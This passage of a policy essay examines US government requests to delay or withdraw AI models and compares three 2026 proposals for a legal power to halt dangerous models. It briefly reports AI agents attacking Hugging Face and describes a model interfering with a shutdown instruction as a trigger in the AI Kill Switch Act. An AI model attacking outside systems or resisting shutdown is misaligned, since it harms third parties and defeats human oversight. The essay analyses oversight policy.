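Trusted partners raise a more political problem. The Center for American Progress notes that officials could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a powerful new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee waited. They could also hold back one company's model and clear one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could currently rule them out. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who would decide some of these cases, is already under scrutiny. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions in office. That investigation concerns chip exports, not AI models, and has not yet shown that he did anything wrong.

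The government can fairly defend meeting with only a few companies on the grounds that very few build models at this level, and that a small meeting is quicker and less likely to leak. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that choosing partners gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", and that companies left out may be less prepared for new cyber threats. They think better security outweighs these drawbacks.

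They may be right, but officials could reduce the downside considerably by publishing the criteria for early access. For example, they could let any company apply if it maintains widely used software or runs part of the electricity grid. After the model's general release, they could publish the list of companies admitted. Officials with a financial interest in a developer or one of its rivals should take no part. The government should also brief smaller developers at the same time as large ones, even if it expects to test only a few models.

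Limited testing capacity could lead to unequal treatment. CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan, according to Axios. If three companies submit models in the same month, two may have to wait. A published rule for the testing order would at least let the companies check whether officials had moved a favoured company to the front.

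### Who pays when a model disappears?

A request without legal force can still harm people who had no part in discussing it, such as the security teams left out of OpenAI's preview. Those people may have almost no one to sue, like the telephone companies' customers after Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008.

Officials would answer that a dangerous release can harm outsiders far more than a delay can, and that the threat of claims would make them hesitate in an emergency. These arguments are persuasive for a two-week delay to a product nobody has used yet, but less so when a company has to withdraw a model that a hospital or law firm has built into its daily work, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

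Before asking a company to withdraw a model, officials should find out who depends on it. They could ask the company to warn users, exempt essential services or keep an older version running. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has useful provisions on this. A company that received a shutdown order would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Officials writing rules under the bill would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and ways of moving it to a backup system.

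Compensation is harder. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with new safety rules. That would help the victims of an unsafe model, but not the customers of a company that withdrew a safe one because an official was worried. The government could compensate businesses for losses they can document. That would give it a reason not to make requests too readily, which it lacks when others bear the whole cost.

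### Whose decision was it?

The White House denied having approved the release of GPT-5.6, while OpenAI spoke of a green light. If criminals had used the model to shut down a port in August 2026, OpenAI could have pointed out that the government had tested it for two weeks, and the White House could have replied that the release was entirely OpenAI's choice. If the delay had instead left the port without a tool to find the flaw before criminals did, each could have blamed the other for the delay.

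Shared decisions always blur responsibility somewhat. OpenAI would probably have remained liable in court whatever officials had said, but voters and customers can't judge the company or the officials if both can disown the result. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that a review lets companies and officials exchange information, whereas accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The group runs self-regulation programmes for industry, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction fits the GPT-5.6 case well.

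A short joint statement at the end of each review would make it harder for the government and the company to blame each other. The government would say what it had tested, what it had not and whether it had asked for changes. The company would say which changes it had made and confirm that the decision to release was its own. Neither would have to reveal how to exploit a flaw. The statement would also discourage the public from assuming that a model is safe just because an overstretched agency reviewed it for two weeks.

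### When companies need to wait together

Developers that agree with each other to hold back their models risk breaking competition law, even if officials asked them to do it, as Japan's oil executives discovered. In the United States, section 708 of the Defense Production Act addresses this problem with a procedure for government-sponsored *voluntary agreements* between companies.

The president, or an official acting for him, must first determine that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparations for it. An official chairs the companies' meetings and keeps a full transcript, and the competition authorities receive notice. The attorney general must conclude in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

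In return, a company gets a defence against competition claims over what it does to carry out the agreement. It has to prove that it kept to the terms, and it loses the defence if its purpose was to evade the law. It also has a defence if it breaks a contract during an emergency, provided that carrying out the agreement was the main cause. That defence would help a developer whose customers sued over a withdrawn model, though the customers would bear the loss.

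The procedure provides much of what requests to AI developers lack, including a record, written findings and an expiry date, but it is slow to set up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. The agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency.

Officials would therefore have to negotiate an AI agreement before they needed it. Signatories could agree, for example, that if testers find a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, they will all hold back comparable models for 14 days. In an emergency, officials would only have to establish that the condition had been met. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would be an obvious starting point, but smaller developers should be able to join on the same terms. Otherwise, the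 agreement could become a cartel of the leaders. A voluntary agreement would be a much milder use of the Act than an order. Trump had not invoked the Act against AI developers by July, according to Axios.

### Three proposals for a power to stop a model

These remedies would make requests more open, but a company could still refuse. Three proposals from 2026 would give the government legal power to stop a dangerous model.

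Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed bill in July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

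The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. Unless the danger was too urgent, he would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, he would have to issue a final order based on a full written finding. The final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it on fresh findings. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

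Outside auditors would help detect catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but it could challenge a provisional order only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that began in June each lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill both could have ended before any judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary could choose who heard the company's objections in the meantime.

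The company would still be better off than Anthropic was in June. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public might not see it, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that expired.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu describes it as a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk. The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Homeland Security Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or unintentionally killing ten people or causing $100 million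 in economic damage.

The Secretary could then order anything from cutting off certain users to a complete shutdown, as long as the action was proportionate. The bill sets no time limit on an order. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if he didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Officials would have to verify that the company had obeyed, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

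The Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that preceded it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Act also would not have supported either of the government's actions in June, because neither GPT-5.6 nor the two Anthropic models had caused a covered incident.

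Amodei made the third proposal on 10 June, two days before the export-control order. He called for legal authority to block or reverse the release of models that fail compulsory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

Amodei went further on 30 November, when he proposed five rules for Congress to adopt. One would let the government block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Officials could act before an incident was even imminent. The Business Times describes any such block as temporary. Another rule would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord, but argued that even one company breaking its voluntary promises could put the public at risk.

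His outline sets a lower bar for a halt than a bill his company drafted earlier. That bill used almost the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report. Only the Commerce Department could have sought a halt, and a federal judge in Washington would have had to grant it. A judge can act within hours in an urgent case, so this might not have caused much delay, and it would have given the company an independent hearing before it lost its product. Some politicians want more than a power to halt individual models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

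| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | An incident that has already occurred | Capabilities outrun safeguards |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit | Temporary |
| Review | Hearing within the department, then a court once the order is final | Request to reconsider, then an appeals court | Under Anthropic's earlier draft bill, a judge would decide first |
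| Status in early December 2026 | In committee, while Trahan rewrites it | In committee | An outline for Congress |

None of these bills was close to becoming law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought it could become part of a larger bill ready for a vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was revising the act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would let states keep stricter safety laws. Lieu, who had just won a place in his party's House leadership, wanted Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrived in January.

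Trump could veto either bill. He has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, and the FRONTIER Act would also restrict his own powers. Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes.

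### Would officials still make requests?

Lieu argues that the government has nothing "between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". With a graduated power, officials could order a company to restrict one feature or one group of users, and would have less need to improvise. But they would probably still ask first. When Japan's governors gained the power to fine businesses during the pandemic, a request remained the first step.

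The request would also put more pressure on the company, because it would know what might follow, though how much more depends on what officials ask for. Suppose that holding back a model costs a company $2 million a day and that refusing could lead only to a 45-day order, costing $90 million (these figures are invented). A two-week delay would cost $28 million, so the company would agree if it thought the chance of an order was above 31 percent. If officials asked for the full 45 days, the company would have little to gain by agreeing. It could refuse and make them issue the order, which would come with reasons and a chance of a hearing.

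A formal power would therefore strengthen short requests backed by good evidence and weaken long or poorly supported ones. A government should want roughly that result, but it depends on officials having no other way to threaten the company. If they can also cancel its contracts or restrict its exports, a new power only adds to the pressure. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave those other threats in place.

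Under the FRONTIER Act, officials, including the president, would have to use the bill's procedure if they wanted to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, and a company could sue if the department tried. The bill might even cover a request, since it includes any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. In practice this would rarely matter, because a company that has agreed to a request seldom wants to sue over it.

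The rule applies only if officials act because of an *imminent catastrophic* risk, so they would have more freedom if they said the danger was smaller or further away. They could have said so honestly about GPT-5.6, which had not produced a complete working exploit on its own in OpenAI's tests. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent testing of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Until it has them, officials will have to rely on requests to deal with such weaknesses early. Congress could close much of the gap by requiring a written record, an expiry date and notice to its committees whenever officials ask a company to hold back a model, however serious they say the danger is.
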